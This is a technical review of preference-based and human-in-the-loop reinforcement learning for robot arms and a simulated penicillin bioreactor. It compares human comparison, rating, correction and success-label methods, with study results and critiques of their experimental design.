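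People can be consistent and still judge badly. Someone who always prefers the faster arm and never notices a collision would score 100% for consistency. The tool may also have made people more consistent by drawing their attention to the same few measurements. That is useful if those measurements cover what matters, but an expert's impression of an attempt might depend on something the charts don't include.

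People weren't good at recognising their own unreliability. Those with the plain interface contradicted themselves about twice as often as the other group, but their confidence ratings were not significantly different (4.8 versus 5.3 out of 7). Both groups were equally unsure whether they had missed important details. Boredom was also a problem, and one of the first 12 participants called the work "incredibly tedious" after only 36 pairs.

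The time per comparison depends on the length of the clips and on how much else the judge has to look at. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people compared short clips of simulated robots at a rate of 8.7 pairs a minute.

| Study | What people compared | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3 to 5 |
| White and colleagues | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 7 |
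| Lyu and colleagues, plain interface | Whole attempts of up to 8 seconds | 12 |
| Lyu and colleagues, new tool | Whole attempts of up to 8 seconds | 16 |
| Merk and colleagues | Clips of 1.25 seconds | 16, including training time |

At 16 seconds each, the 10,000 comparisons behind some benchmark results would take a person over a week of full-time work.

Much less is known about how often two judges agree. Lyu and colleagues measured whether people agreed with themselves. Merk and colleagues used one judge and left agreement between independent judges to future work. White and colleagues had several people train the same simulated robot, but each person judged different clips, so the results show only how much the trained policies varied. Agreement matters for tacit skill because a preference that only one person holds might reflect skill or just habit.

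### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of shifting people's answers in the van game and showed that instructions can do so. All participants first learned the same scoring rules, so any difference between groups had to come from how the researchers asked.

Displaying a number had the strongest effect. In an experiment with 124 people, some saw the summed reward of each segment, some saw its regret and some saw neither. Nobody told them to use the number, but their choices moved towards the measure they were shown (p < 0.01 for both). A real project couldn't do this, because it would need to know the reward already. But any figure that an interface displays may influence choices in the same way, including the charts in Lyu and colleagues' tool.

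Changing only the question's wording had a smaller effect. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly towards summed reward (p < 0.05). Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them towards regret, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

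In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers tried a third wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped that people would take into account where the van ended up, luck included. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Engineers can't assume that people will understand a reworded question as intended.

Answers that fit the assumed formula better usually produced better policies, but not always. People who learned to calculate summed reward gave answers that followed it closely, yet policies trained on those answers did worse than policies trained on answers from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what can be learned from comparing summed rewards, which cleaner data can't remove.

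The paper also cites earlier research in which people changed their answers because they believed a machine would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the machine a norm they thought it should follow.

### Ratings of single clips

A judge comparing clips of two attempts can't say that one is better but both are bad. White and colleagues instead had people rate one clip at a time, on scales that ranged from two levels ("bad" and "good") to eight.

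The reward model predicts a return for each clip, and the program rescales these returns so that they run from 0 to 1. It then sets the boundaries between levels to match how often the person used each one. If someone called 30 clips out of 100 bad, the boundary between bad and good falls between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. A strict judge and a lenient one therefore get different boundaries. For a clip with rescaled return R, the chance of a given level is proportional to

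exp(−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

Here k sets how reliable the ratings are assumed to be. With five equal levels, a k of 30 and a clip exactly in the middle of the scale, the formula gives the middle level a 62% chance and each of its neighbours 19%. Training adjusts the predicted returns until these chances fit the ratings.

The 20 participants had no knowledge of the simulated robots. Each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. Ratings had only two levels in this test. Participants gave 14 ratings a minute, compared with 8.7 comparisons, and the gap was widest for the running cheetah, where the two clips in a pair often looked alike. They found ratings less demanding and less discouraging, but were evenly split on which method they liked more.

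Policies trained on ratings were about as good as those trained on comparisons, or better. With six or seven people per robot, individual results had a large effect on the averages. One person's ratings left the cheetah with a final score below −10, while most other runs ended above 20. White and colleagues also report averages for the three best participants on each robot, where ratings had a clearer lead. These averages leave out the people who struggled, and a real project couldn't know in advance who they would be.

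In a separate test, one of the researchers rated the cheetah using scales with different numbers of levels. Three to seven levels worked better than two or eight. With too many levels, it is hard to define each one and to use them consistently.

For expert skill, the main weakness of ratings is that the program learns nothing about differences between attempts with the same rating. If a skilled operator rates two landings "good", the program can't learn that she prefers the first. White and colleagues suggest using ratings early in training, when most attempts are plainly bad, and comparisons later to refine the good ones, but they haven't tested this.

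It may also be possible to get ratings from observers' brain activity without asking for them. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, used the electrical response that the brain produces when a person notices an error. A program estimated the probability of this response from scalp recordings, and a simulated arm earned more reward when the probability was low. Combined with rewards for the task itself, this worked about as well as a detailed handwritten reward. However, the recordings came from existing data on 12 people who had watched a different robot. The experiment therefore shows that an arm can learn from a signal this noisy, but it did not test whether an observer's brain would react to the arm's own mistakes.

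### Asking for reasons

Asking judges for their reasons is another way to get more information from each answer. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving off-road around obstacles. For each answer, the judges gave one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model was trained to predict both the choice and the reasons. The policy was trained on the ordinary task reward plus a fraction of the learned reward.

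The researchers also tried a simpler addition called regularisation, which needs no extra information from the judge. It penalises the reward model for very large rewards and for sudden changes from one time step to the next. Three people then compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy had produced them. These results are for the larger of the two shares tested:

| What the reward model learned from | Drives that reached the goal safely | Drives that the three people preferred |
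|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices with regularisation | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 73% | 80% |

Reasons made a large difference to how people judged the driving, but regularisation alone did at least as well, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain on either measure. With the smaller share of learned reward, the combination had a slightly higher success rate than regularisation alone (78% against 75%), but four test scenes and three judges are too few to settle such small differences. Part of the benefit of stated reasons may therefore come from stabilising a reward model that has too little data, which engineers can do with fewer resources through regularisation.

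Asking judges to pick reasons from a list also works against the original purpose of comparisons, which was to capture preferences that experts can't explain. A list helps only when the judge knows why she prefers a drive and the list includes that reason. Asking separately which attempt is smoother or safer, as some work on physical robot arms does, has the same limitation. When an expert can't explain her preference, no tag matches it, and she may pick whichever sounds most plausible if the interface requires one.

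### When users want different things

Judges can disagree because they want different things, as well as because they make errors. The Bradley-Terry model treats both kinds of disagreement the same way. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer a fast walk and 40 prefer a steady one. A reward model trained on all their answers gives the fast walk a return about 0.41 higher, because that difference produces a 60% chance of choosing it. One hesitant judge who chose the fast walk six times in ten would lead to the same reward. A policy that maximises this reward always walks fast, even for the 40 people who prefer a steady walk.

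Training a separate policy for each person avoids this but requires many answers from each one. It may also be impractical for a medical device. US regulators require software validation and clinical evaluation for powered exoskeletons, and a manufacturer could hardly repeat these for every user. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called PREC, which sorts users into a few groups and trains one policy for each group.

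1. A neural network learns to predict how each action changes the robot's state. This uses everyone's recordings but none of their judgements, so mistaken answers can't affect it.
2. The program starts with one reward model per group and checks which of them best explains each user's ratings of clips as good or bad. It assigns the user to that group.
3. Each group's reward model trains on its members' ratings, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a group with few members doesn't fit their quirks too closely.
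4. The program repeats the second and third steps until it reaches a set stopping point, then trains a policy for each group.

In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, each of 30 users rated 50 or 100 clips. PREC with three or five groups satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the ratings.

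All 30 users were programs that scored each clip on three qualities, such as stable posture, steady direction and keeping to a target speed, and rated it good if the weighted total passed a fixed threshold. The users differed only in their weights, so they are probably easier to group than people. A person may care about a quality that nobody else considers, or may change standards halfway through, like the participant who saw the robot pick up a fallen can. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real users and physical robots to future work.

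The same problem would arise with expert operators. If two pilots prefer different approaches to a runway, both may be flying well in different styles, or one may have a bad habit. PREC could put them in separate groups, but it would train a policy for each group even if one reflected a bad habit.

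## Trials on physical robot arms

Hopper's 70 hours of backflip practice passed quickly because they were simulated. The same amount of practice on a physical arm would take at least 70 hours, and someone would have to reset the task between attempts, for example by unfolding a shirt, putting toast back on its tray or pulling a plug out of its socket. Failed attempts also wear out the arm and may break whatever it is holding, so a policy can't learn by making random movements until something works.

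These constraints make it hard to use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm common in training language models. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from the current policy's attempts, discards them and needs new ones. A language model can write thousands of answers in the time an arm takes to fold one pair of shorts.

Robot researchers therefore reuse stored attempts, as PEBBLE does, and start from a policy that already partly works. This is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Its developers train it on up to tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The acrobatic drone avoided most of these difficulties by practising in a simulator, but cloth and food are harder to simulate than flight.

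People's time is also scarce, and they can spend it comparing attempts, correcting the robot or simply marking which attempts succeeded.

### Comparing one quality at a time

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue for more detailed comparisons in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. Suppose a robot has to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt it uses a spatula but drops the toast. In another it delivers the toast but picks it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic. A judge who must name one overall winner could reasonably choose either, and the reward model gets no information about which fault decided the choice.

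Freeform Preference Learning (FPL) asks about each quality separately:

1. The judge watches videos of two complete attempts side by side and compares them on several named qualities, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. If the judge calls them equal on one quality, the program drops that answer.
2. One reward model learns to score an attempt on any quality. It receives the images and the name of the quality in ordinary words, so it can treat "fast" and "speed" alike.
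3. The program scores every recorded attempt on a chosen set of qualities. The policy then learns to reproduce the recorded actions, with those scores as part of its input.
4. The new policy makes more attempts, the judge compares them, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model's loss is the Bradley-Terry loss added up over the qualities q that the judge compared:

loss = −sum over q of log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner on q, q) − r(loser on q, q))))]

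The judge can prefer different attempts on different qualities. Suppose the model scores the spatula attempt 3 for hygiene and 1 for plating, and scores the other attempt 2 for each. If the judge prefers the spatula attempt on hygiene and the other on plating, the model gave each of those answers a probability of 73%, and the total loss is 0.63.

An attempt's score r is the sum of its scores at each time step. Each step's score can depend on everything the robot has done so far, as in Kim and colleagues' transformer.

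The policy's loss contains no reward to maximise:

policy loss = −sum over steps of log π(action given state, q₁, score on q₁, q₂, score on q₂, …)

The policy learns from both good and bad attempts, with each attempt's scores written into the instruction paired with it. One toast instruction included "hygiene: -2.1", which means 2.1 standard deviations below the average. To get a clean delivery, the operator writes a high hygiene score instead, and the policy produces the kind of movement that earned such scores in the recordings. The operator has to choose these targets with some care, because a score far above any in the recordings would take the policy outside what it has learned.

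### Results on six tasks

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a Franka arm with two cameras. The starting policy was π0.5, a VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. One task was to lay a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery. The others were to plate toast, fold a pair of shorts three times and put a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator chose. Each method made about 20 attempts per task, with these success rates:

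| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, as many pairs as FPL | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| FPL | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The study's reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and 37%. The abstract reports it for all six tasks, but it comes from the four physical ones. The toast result is much clearer than the shorts result, which is weak evidence on its own. The shorts rates of 55% and 30% represent 11 and 6 successes, and chance could produce that difference.

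The design of the cube task also favours FPL, because an FPL operator can choose a bowl by asking for a high score on "orange bowl". The other policies gave the operator no such control and mostly scored near the 33% expected from chance. FPL's lead over the next best method is still large without this task, at 33 points instead of 38.

In the first simulated task, an arm had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. FPL succeeded 84% of the time and overall comparisons 79%, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Torne and colleagues also tried a policy that used the multi-quality reward model but averaged its scores and copied high-scoring attempts more heavily, and it succeeded only 18% of the time. On this task, how the policy used the scores mattered far more than whether judges compared several qualities or one.

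Judging qualities separately helped in the other simulated task, placing a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When the operator asked for both speed and the right peg, FPL took 253 steps on average, compared with about 392 for the method that used overall comparisons and a similar number of answers. FPL thus combined two qualities that never occurred together in its data. The same policy could also switch to the left peg on request, without further training.

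### Whether the baselines had equal help

FPL's judges answered several questions about each pair, so a fair test has to count answers and time as well as pairs. The last column below shows the larger set of overall comparisons:

| Task | Demonstrations | Robot attempts | Pairs judged for FPL | Qualities | Overall comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 100 | 270 | 325 | 5 | 1,625 |
| Toast | 148 | 128 | 295 | 5 | 1,492 |
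| Shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 | 10 | 1,336 |
| Cube | 0 | 400 | 250 | 3 | 800 |

Multiplying FPL's pairs by the number of qualities gives roughly the number in the last column, except for shorts. For shorts, FPL could use up to 2,390 answers, compared with 1,336, because Torne and colleagues found a full match too costly.

Overall comparisons took more human time than FPL. A judge has to watch both videos before answering anything, and FPL spreads that effort over several answers, which made each answer about 1.85 times as quick to collect. With an equal number of answers, judges therefore spent nearly twice as long on overall comparisons. Even for shorts, they spent longer than FPL's judges. FPL's advantage over overall comparisons therefore can't come from extra labelling effort.

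The 38-point figure comes from a less evenly matched test. The policy that copied successful attempts needed only one success label per attempt, or 128 labels for toast, while FPL used nearly 1,500 answers. No test used the extra time to collect more demonstrations or correct the robot, and the physical tests left out the stronger methods that learn from success signals. The results show that detailed comparisons add a great deal to a simple use of success labels, but not whether collecting them is the best use of the extra hours.

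Part of the gain probably came from qualities that success labels captured poorly. Policies trained on those labels learned where the plates belonged but often dropped them instead of setting them down. Rewarding only perfect table settings gave too few examples to learn from, and rewarding imperfect ones reinforced careless handling.

For the toast task, the judges named the qualities themselves, producing 41 labels that fall into six topics. The other three physical tasks used lists fixed in advance. In both cases, FPL has the same limit as Nayak and colleagues' lists of reasons, unless "overall quality" stays on the list. But judges can name a quality such as "smooth" or "careful" without defining it. These qualities are hard to turn into a formula, so FPL can capture some tacit skill that a written rule can't.

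### Stepping in while the robot works

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system built around interventions in which an operator uses a handheld controller to show the robot a good grasp when it needs one. Comparing two failed grasps would only indicate which was better.

1. The operator spends about five minutes steering the arm to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. Its verdict is the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
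2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The arm practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over briefly with a 3D mouse and then lets go.
4. The program trains the policy on equal shares of human data and data from practice, reusing both many times. A separate controller keeps the contact between arm and object safe.

The policy learns to finish quickly because of the discount factor, even though nobody judges its speed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and a reward of 1 for success, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61 at the start, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37. The fastest reliable method therefore has the highest return.

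HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of a dozen tasks, most after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. Luo and colleagues compared it with policies that copied human actions and had no success signal. For the four tasks below, the rival policy had as many practice attempts and a similar number of corrections:

| Task | Training time | Success, copying only | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
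|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

These gaps show what practising for a reward adds to corrections. A second test removed the corrections instead. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. That movement is so quick that an operator could hardly correct it. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

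This approach requires an operator to stay beside the robot throughout training, though she has less and less to do. An operator can judge recordings at any time, but this isn't obviously quicker. Lyu and colleagues found that each comparison of short attempts took 12 to 16 seconds. At that rate, FPL's 295 toast pairs would take about three hours to judge, allowing for its extra questions.

HIL-SERL's tasks suit it well because each has a clear success condition, such as a memory card being in its slot, and camera images usually show whether it has been met. Each policy is a small network trained on a single task, so training for the next task starts almost from scratch.

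### Success and time remaining

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used the same ingredients to improve a large VLA. They trained it with a method they called Recap to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

A robot trained only on demonstrations is often unreliable. As Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains, a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger mistake. The robot needs to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

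Recap begins with a label of success or failure for each attempt. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at a successful end and a large negative number at a failed one. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images. If the robot is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The program then asks how much a short run of actions changed the outlook:

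advantage = reward during the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps, so the value is −300. Fifty steps later, the value is −240. The advantage is −50 − 240 + 300 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the later value is −270, the advantage is −20. Advantage resembles regret with the sign reversed, except that it measures behaviour against what the robot and its operators usually achieve rather than the best possible behaviour.

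A value function spreads one label over the steps of a long attempt. When a robot struggles to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine, the mistake may be the angle at which it gripped the holder earlier. The value estimated by a good value function drops at the grip, which identifies the grip as the mistake. Someone judging only a one-second clip of the failed insertion couldn't have known that the grip was at fault.

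The policy trains on all the data, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. During practice on a new task, the researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data counts as positive, and they also count every human correction as positive. At run time, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". FPL steers its policy in much the same way, but with several scores that come from comparisons.

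### What the practice achieved

Recap more than doubled successes per hour on the espresso and varied laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations for each task. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues ran the espresso policy for 13 hours straight.

Corrections weren't always necessary. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unassisted attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. Box assembly did need corrections, with 600 unassisted and 360 corrected attempts in each of two rounds. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

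The number of attempts understates the human effort. In Recap, the robots made 843 attempts at espresso, 429 of them with human corrections, and 737 at varied laundry, 287 of them with corrections. If no attempt ran past the limits used in testing, 200 seconds for espresso and 500 for laundry, the robots practised for at most 47 hours on espresso and 102 on laundry. An expert had to watch the attempts with corrections, ready to take over, for up to 24 hours on espresso and 40 on laundry. People also labelled every attempt and reset the scene afterwards. Recap is therefore a much larger undertaking than HIL-SERL, though its tasks are longer and more varied.

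Amin and colleagues also trained a modified version of PPO on the same attempts that Recap had used for T-shirts and shorts. They had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable, and it struggled to improve on the starting policy. This shows that PPO makes poor use of stored attempts. It might do better with a constant supply of fresh ones, but a physical robot can't provide that.

Taking over to correct the robot interrupts it, and even an expert's corrections vary in quality. Corrections work best for large, obvious errors and do little to make the robot faster. As the T-shirt policy approached the expert's pace, people struggled to correct it at all. The program also treats every correction as good, although an operator may take over because of real danger, impatience or a personal habit. The same problem arises when drivers take over from partly automated cars.

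FPL has been compared with this approach only in simulation. On the bread-and-can task, a simplified version of Recap succeeded 17% of the time, against FPL's 84%. The recordings contained few complete successes, so a success signal provided little information. But the simplified version measured advantage over a single step instead of 50, and it started without a pretrained model. The result supports using comparisons when success is rare, but it is weaker evidence for using them on a robot that already succeeds half the time.

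### Successors in 2026

Later work at the same company cut the amount of practice. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, leave the VLA unchanged and compress what it has extracted from the camera images into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small policy takes these numbers and the VLA's proposed movement, then adjusts the movement. Its loss is

loss = −predicted return of the adjusted movement + β × (distance from the VLA's proposal)²

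The second term keeps the robot's policy close to the vision-language-action (VLA) model's already competent policy, just as a penalty keeps a language model close to its pretrained version.

The small policy handles only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task, such as getting a plug into a socket. A person decides when it takes over, can correct it as it works, and labels the result. Each task needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then 400 to 1,000 practice attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. On a difficult screw, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%. The robot was already reliable with two easier plugs, and it became about three times as fast in the hard part.

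Half of the trained policy's insertions of an Ethernet plug were faster than the expert's fastest demonstration. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it slightly, which no demonstrator had done. Training on a success signal can therefore produce techniques that the operators didn't have. Human comparisons might reward such a technique once it appeared, but the robot would still have to find it through practice.

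HIL-SERL did badly on the same plug, even though Xu and colleagues gave it an equal amount of data. It chose 50 actions per second, one at a time, so it had to learn from a single reward that came after hundreds of choices. The new method chose ten actions at once. HIL-SERL's perfect record from 2024 evidently depended partly on how its researchers had set up the tasks.

Practice on each task may also become less important. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a general model that matches individually tuned models on a wide range of skilled tasks. By October 2026, the company was letting customers in a trial programme upload their own data and tune its models for their robots.

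### What a success signal misses

The four methods tackle such different tasks that their success rates don't rank them, but they show what each asks of people:

| Method | Human input per task | Practice on the arm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPL | Up to 148 demonstrations; 239 to 325 pairs, each judged on 3 to 10 qualities | 128 to 400 attempts | 55% to 94% |
| HIL-SERL | 20 to 30 demonstrations, examples for the success classifier, usually live corrections | 1 to 6 hours | 100% |
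| Recap | Demonstrations, a success label per attempt, corrections on up to 720 attempts | 600 to 1,920 attempts | Above 90% on most tasks |
| RL Token | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, a success label per attempt, optional corrections | 15 minutes to 5 hours | 65% on the screw, higher on easier tasks |

A success signal captures reliability and speed with little effort, and it can also capture any fault that a person can check at the end. In one test, Amin and colleagues counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up. Two rounds of practice raised the success rate under this rule to 97%. The labels for their main tasks already summarised quality, because raters judged each attempt on several measures and the researchers combined these into success or failure.

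Pass/fail scoring misses the difference when two attempts both succeed but one is better. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, studied peeling, where such cases are common. A good peel is thin, even and unbroken, and the robot has to control the force of the blade on an uneven vegetable. One expert gave each peel a single overall score, and any score above 3 counted as a success.

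In their comparison of ways to collect demonstrations, peels that met this threshold still differed in quality. Operators succeeded in ten out of ten cucumber peels with each method, but the average score was 8.5 when they steered the arm with a 3D mouse and 7.2 when they moved it by hand. Moving the arm by hand took less than a third as long, so a signal based on success and time would have ranked the worse peels higher.

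Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on the expert's scores for whole peels and on thickness labels for each half-second of peel. They used its rewards to adjust a policy learned from demonstrations. Performance improved by up to 40%, though each comparison used only five trials. The expert rated peels one at a time using a fixed scoring guide, so the experiment shows that graded judgement helps on a physical arm, but does not show that comparing peels is a better way to collect that judgement than rating them.

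The most useful kind of operator feedback probably changes as the robot improves. While the robot still fails often, corrections show it how to recover, and success labels are quick to give. Once most attempts succeed, most get the same label, and comparisons between successful attempts could teach the robot to work more carefully and neatly. None of these studies tried corrections and success labels first, then comparisons.

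## Process control: an expert's judgement of a bioreactor

Chemical plants are well suited to comparing runs that already work. A plant usually has a controller that keeps the process going, and an experienced engineer can compare charts of two batches and pick the one she prefers. *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback* (Gerold, Brandner and Lucia, 2026) tests this approach on a simulated reactor that makes penicillin.

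### The reactor and its two controllers

Microorganisms in a tank produce the penicillin. Once a minute, the controller decides how fast to feed them with substrate, the nutrient they live on. Four numbers describe the state of the reactor: the concentrations of biomass (the organisms themselves), substrate and penicillin, and the volume of liquid. Two formulas in the model matter most for the expert's judgement:

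change in penicillin = v × X − (u / V) × P

growth rate of biomass = μ × S / (K₁ + S + S² / K₂)

X is biomass, S substrate, P penicillin, V volume and u the feed rate, and the other letters are constants. The first formula makes penicillin production proportional to biomass, minus a little dilution by the feed, so growing more organisms now speeds up production later. In the second formula, the S² term makes growth slow down when there is too much substrate. Biomass must stay below 3.7 mol per litre, or the organisms may run short of oxygen.

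The reference controller uses model predictive control (MPC). Every minute, it uses the reactor's equations to predict the next 20 minutes, finds the feed plan that minimises an objective function over that period, and applies the plan's first step. The function's value falls as penicillin rises and increases with the square of any change in the feed rate. The biomass limit is a constraint, so the controller rejects any plan it predicts will break the limit.

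Repeating this search can take too long in a large plant, so engineers sometimes train a neural network, which runs much faster, to copy the MPC's decisions. Gerold and colleagues trained one on 25,000 examples, few enough to leave room for improvement. In 100 test batches of 150 minutes, the MPC had an average return of 116.16 and never broke the limit. The network averaged 96.36 and broke the limit three times. The return is mostly the penicillin concentration summed over every minute, so the MPC's return corresponds to an average concentration of about 0.77 mol per litre.

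### What the expert had to decide

The researchers cut 350 ten-minute segments from simulated batches. The segments came from the MPC, its copy, and policies that had gone wrong in earlier rounds of training, for instance by overfeeding. A process expert compared random pairs of segments and either chose the better one or called them equal.

Many of the expert's answers followed a pattern, which the researchers turned into three rules for a program to apply:

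- A segment that breaks the biomass limit loses to one that doesn't. If both break it, they are equal.
- A segment with 1 mol per litre of substrate or more counts as worse.
- If one segment starts with more penicillin than the other ends with, it wins.

The program's rules settled some pairs, so it served in effect as a synthetic judge, and the expert judged the rest, which brought the total to 2,133 comparisons. Gerold and colleagues don't report how many came from each.

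Much of this knowledge was therefore not tacit, or at least didn't stay tacit for long. Someone watched the expert choose and wrote down the rules. Comparisons may be a useful way to get an expert to reveal rules she follows but hasn't listed.

The expert was left mainly with a trade-off between more penicillin now and more biomass, which allows faster production later. Even this is easy to describe, but it is hard to decide how much penicillin an extra unit of biomass is worth. Suppose each unit of biomass makes 0.004 units of penicillin a minute, and segment B ends with one more unit of biomass than segment A but 0.1 units less penicillin. Ignoring dilution and further growth, B catches up after 25 minutes, so B is better with 100 minutes left and A is better with ten. An engineer with the process model could calculate this. The reward model can't fully account for it, because the time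 remaining isn't among its inputs.

The random pairing causes another problem. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, argue that comparisons are meaningful only between trajectories that start from the same state. Their task is to bring a moving system to rest. A system already at rest beats the best recovery from a disturbance, so the comparison doesn't show how good the recovery was. The third bioreactor rule has the same weakness. A badly run segment from late in a batch beats a well-run one from the beginning, so the comparison teaches the reward model that penicillin is valuable, which was already known.

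### Preferences, a formula or both

Gerold and colleagues used three rewards to improve the copy. The preference reward was the average output of three networks trained on the comparisons. The hand-written reward was the negative of the MPC's cost, minus 20 times a penalty for breaking the biomass limit. The hybrid reward added a network's output to the hand-written reward.

The hybrid network learns only what the formula leaves out, because training adds the two together before predicting the expert's choice. If H is the hand-written return of a segment and N is the network's addition, then

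P(judge prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(H(A) + N(A) − H(B) − N(B))))

Suppose the formula gives A a return of 8 and B a return of 9, but the expert prefers A for its biomass. With these returns alone, A has a 27% chance of being chosen. Training pushes the network to add more to A's return than to B's. If it adds 2 more to A's, the chance rises to 73%.

The learned rewards have only six inputs, so they are simple enough to plot. The preference reward favoured high biomass but made the limit less distinct. The hybrid reward kept the formula's sharp drop at the limit, added some reward for biomass and penalised excess substrate, which the formula does not include.

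For each reward, the researchers trained 25 policies that all started from the copy and differed only in their random seeds. They report the best three:

| Reward | Best return | Second | Third | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 106.83 | 106.48 | 103.46 | 0 |
| Hand-written | 108.85 | 105.76 | 104.19 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 110.05 | 104.32 | 100.93 | 0 |

All nine policies beat the copy, and none reached the MPC. The hybrid reward produced both the best and the worst of the nine, and its three policies had the lowest average (105.1, against 105.6 for preferences and 106.3 for the formula). Its lead therefore depends on one run out of 25. The results don't show how a typical run performed, or whether the other 22 policies for each reward stayed within the limit.

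There is still a good argument for the hybrid design. An engineer who can state a limit exactly has no reason to make a network infer it from 2,133 answers, and can use the comparisons for things that are harder to put into a formula.

### Why segment length matters

The preference reward blurred the limit because of how the judge labelled violations. One minute above 3.7 made a whole ten-minute segment lose, and training spread the penalty over all ten minutes. Several of those minutes may have had biomass just below the limit, the best level for making penicillin. Because of the tie rule, a slight overshoot also counted the same as a large one.

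Shorter segments should reduce the problem, because fewer innocent minutes share the blame. Longer segments should help with the trade-off between biomass and product. At the production rate assumed above, one extra unit of biomass adds 0.02 units of penicillin in five minutes and 0.08 in 20, so the benefit is much easier to see on a longer chart. To test this, Gerold and colleagues collected new comparisons of segments lasting 5 and 20 minutes, and also made a mixed set with a third of its data from each length. These are again the best three policies of each kind, with constraint violations in brackets:

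| Segment length | Best return | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 101.68 (0) | 99.20 (0) | 94.11 (0) |
| 10 minutes | 106.83 (0) | 106.48 (0) | 103.46 (0) |
| 20 minutes | 111.53 (283) | 109.21 (171) | 101.44 (0) |
| Mixed | 108.37 (0) | 108.34 (0) | 108.18 (0) |

With five-minute segments, the learned reward began to fall just before the biomass limit, and the policies stayed safe but gained little. One did worse than the copy they had all started from. With 20-minute segments, the expert often chose the steeper penicillin curve, and the reward model learned to reward biomass more than penicillin. Two of the three policies pushed biomass over the limit.

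The three policies trained on the mixed set had nearly identical returns and no violations. This is the study's most useful practical result, and it fits the theoretical trade-off over segment length. It suggests that asking an expert about segments of several lengths is better than searching for a single best length. But preparing the mixed set took three rounds of labelling, and results from a single reactor don't establish which lengths would suit a process that changes over seconds or days.

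### The direct method's violations

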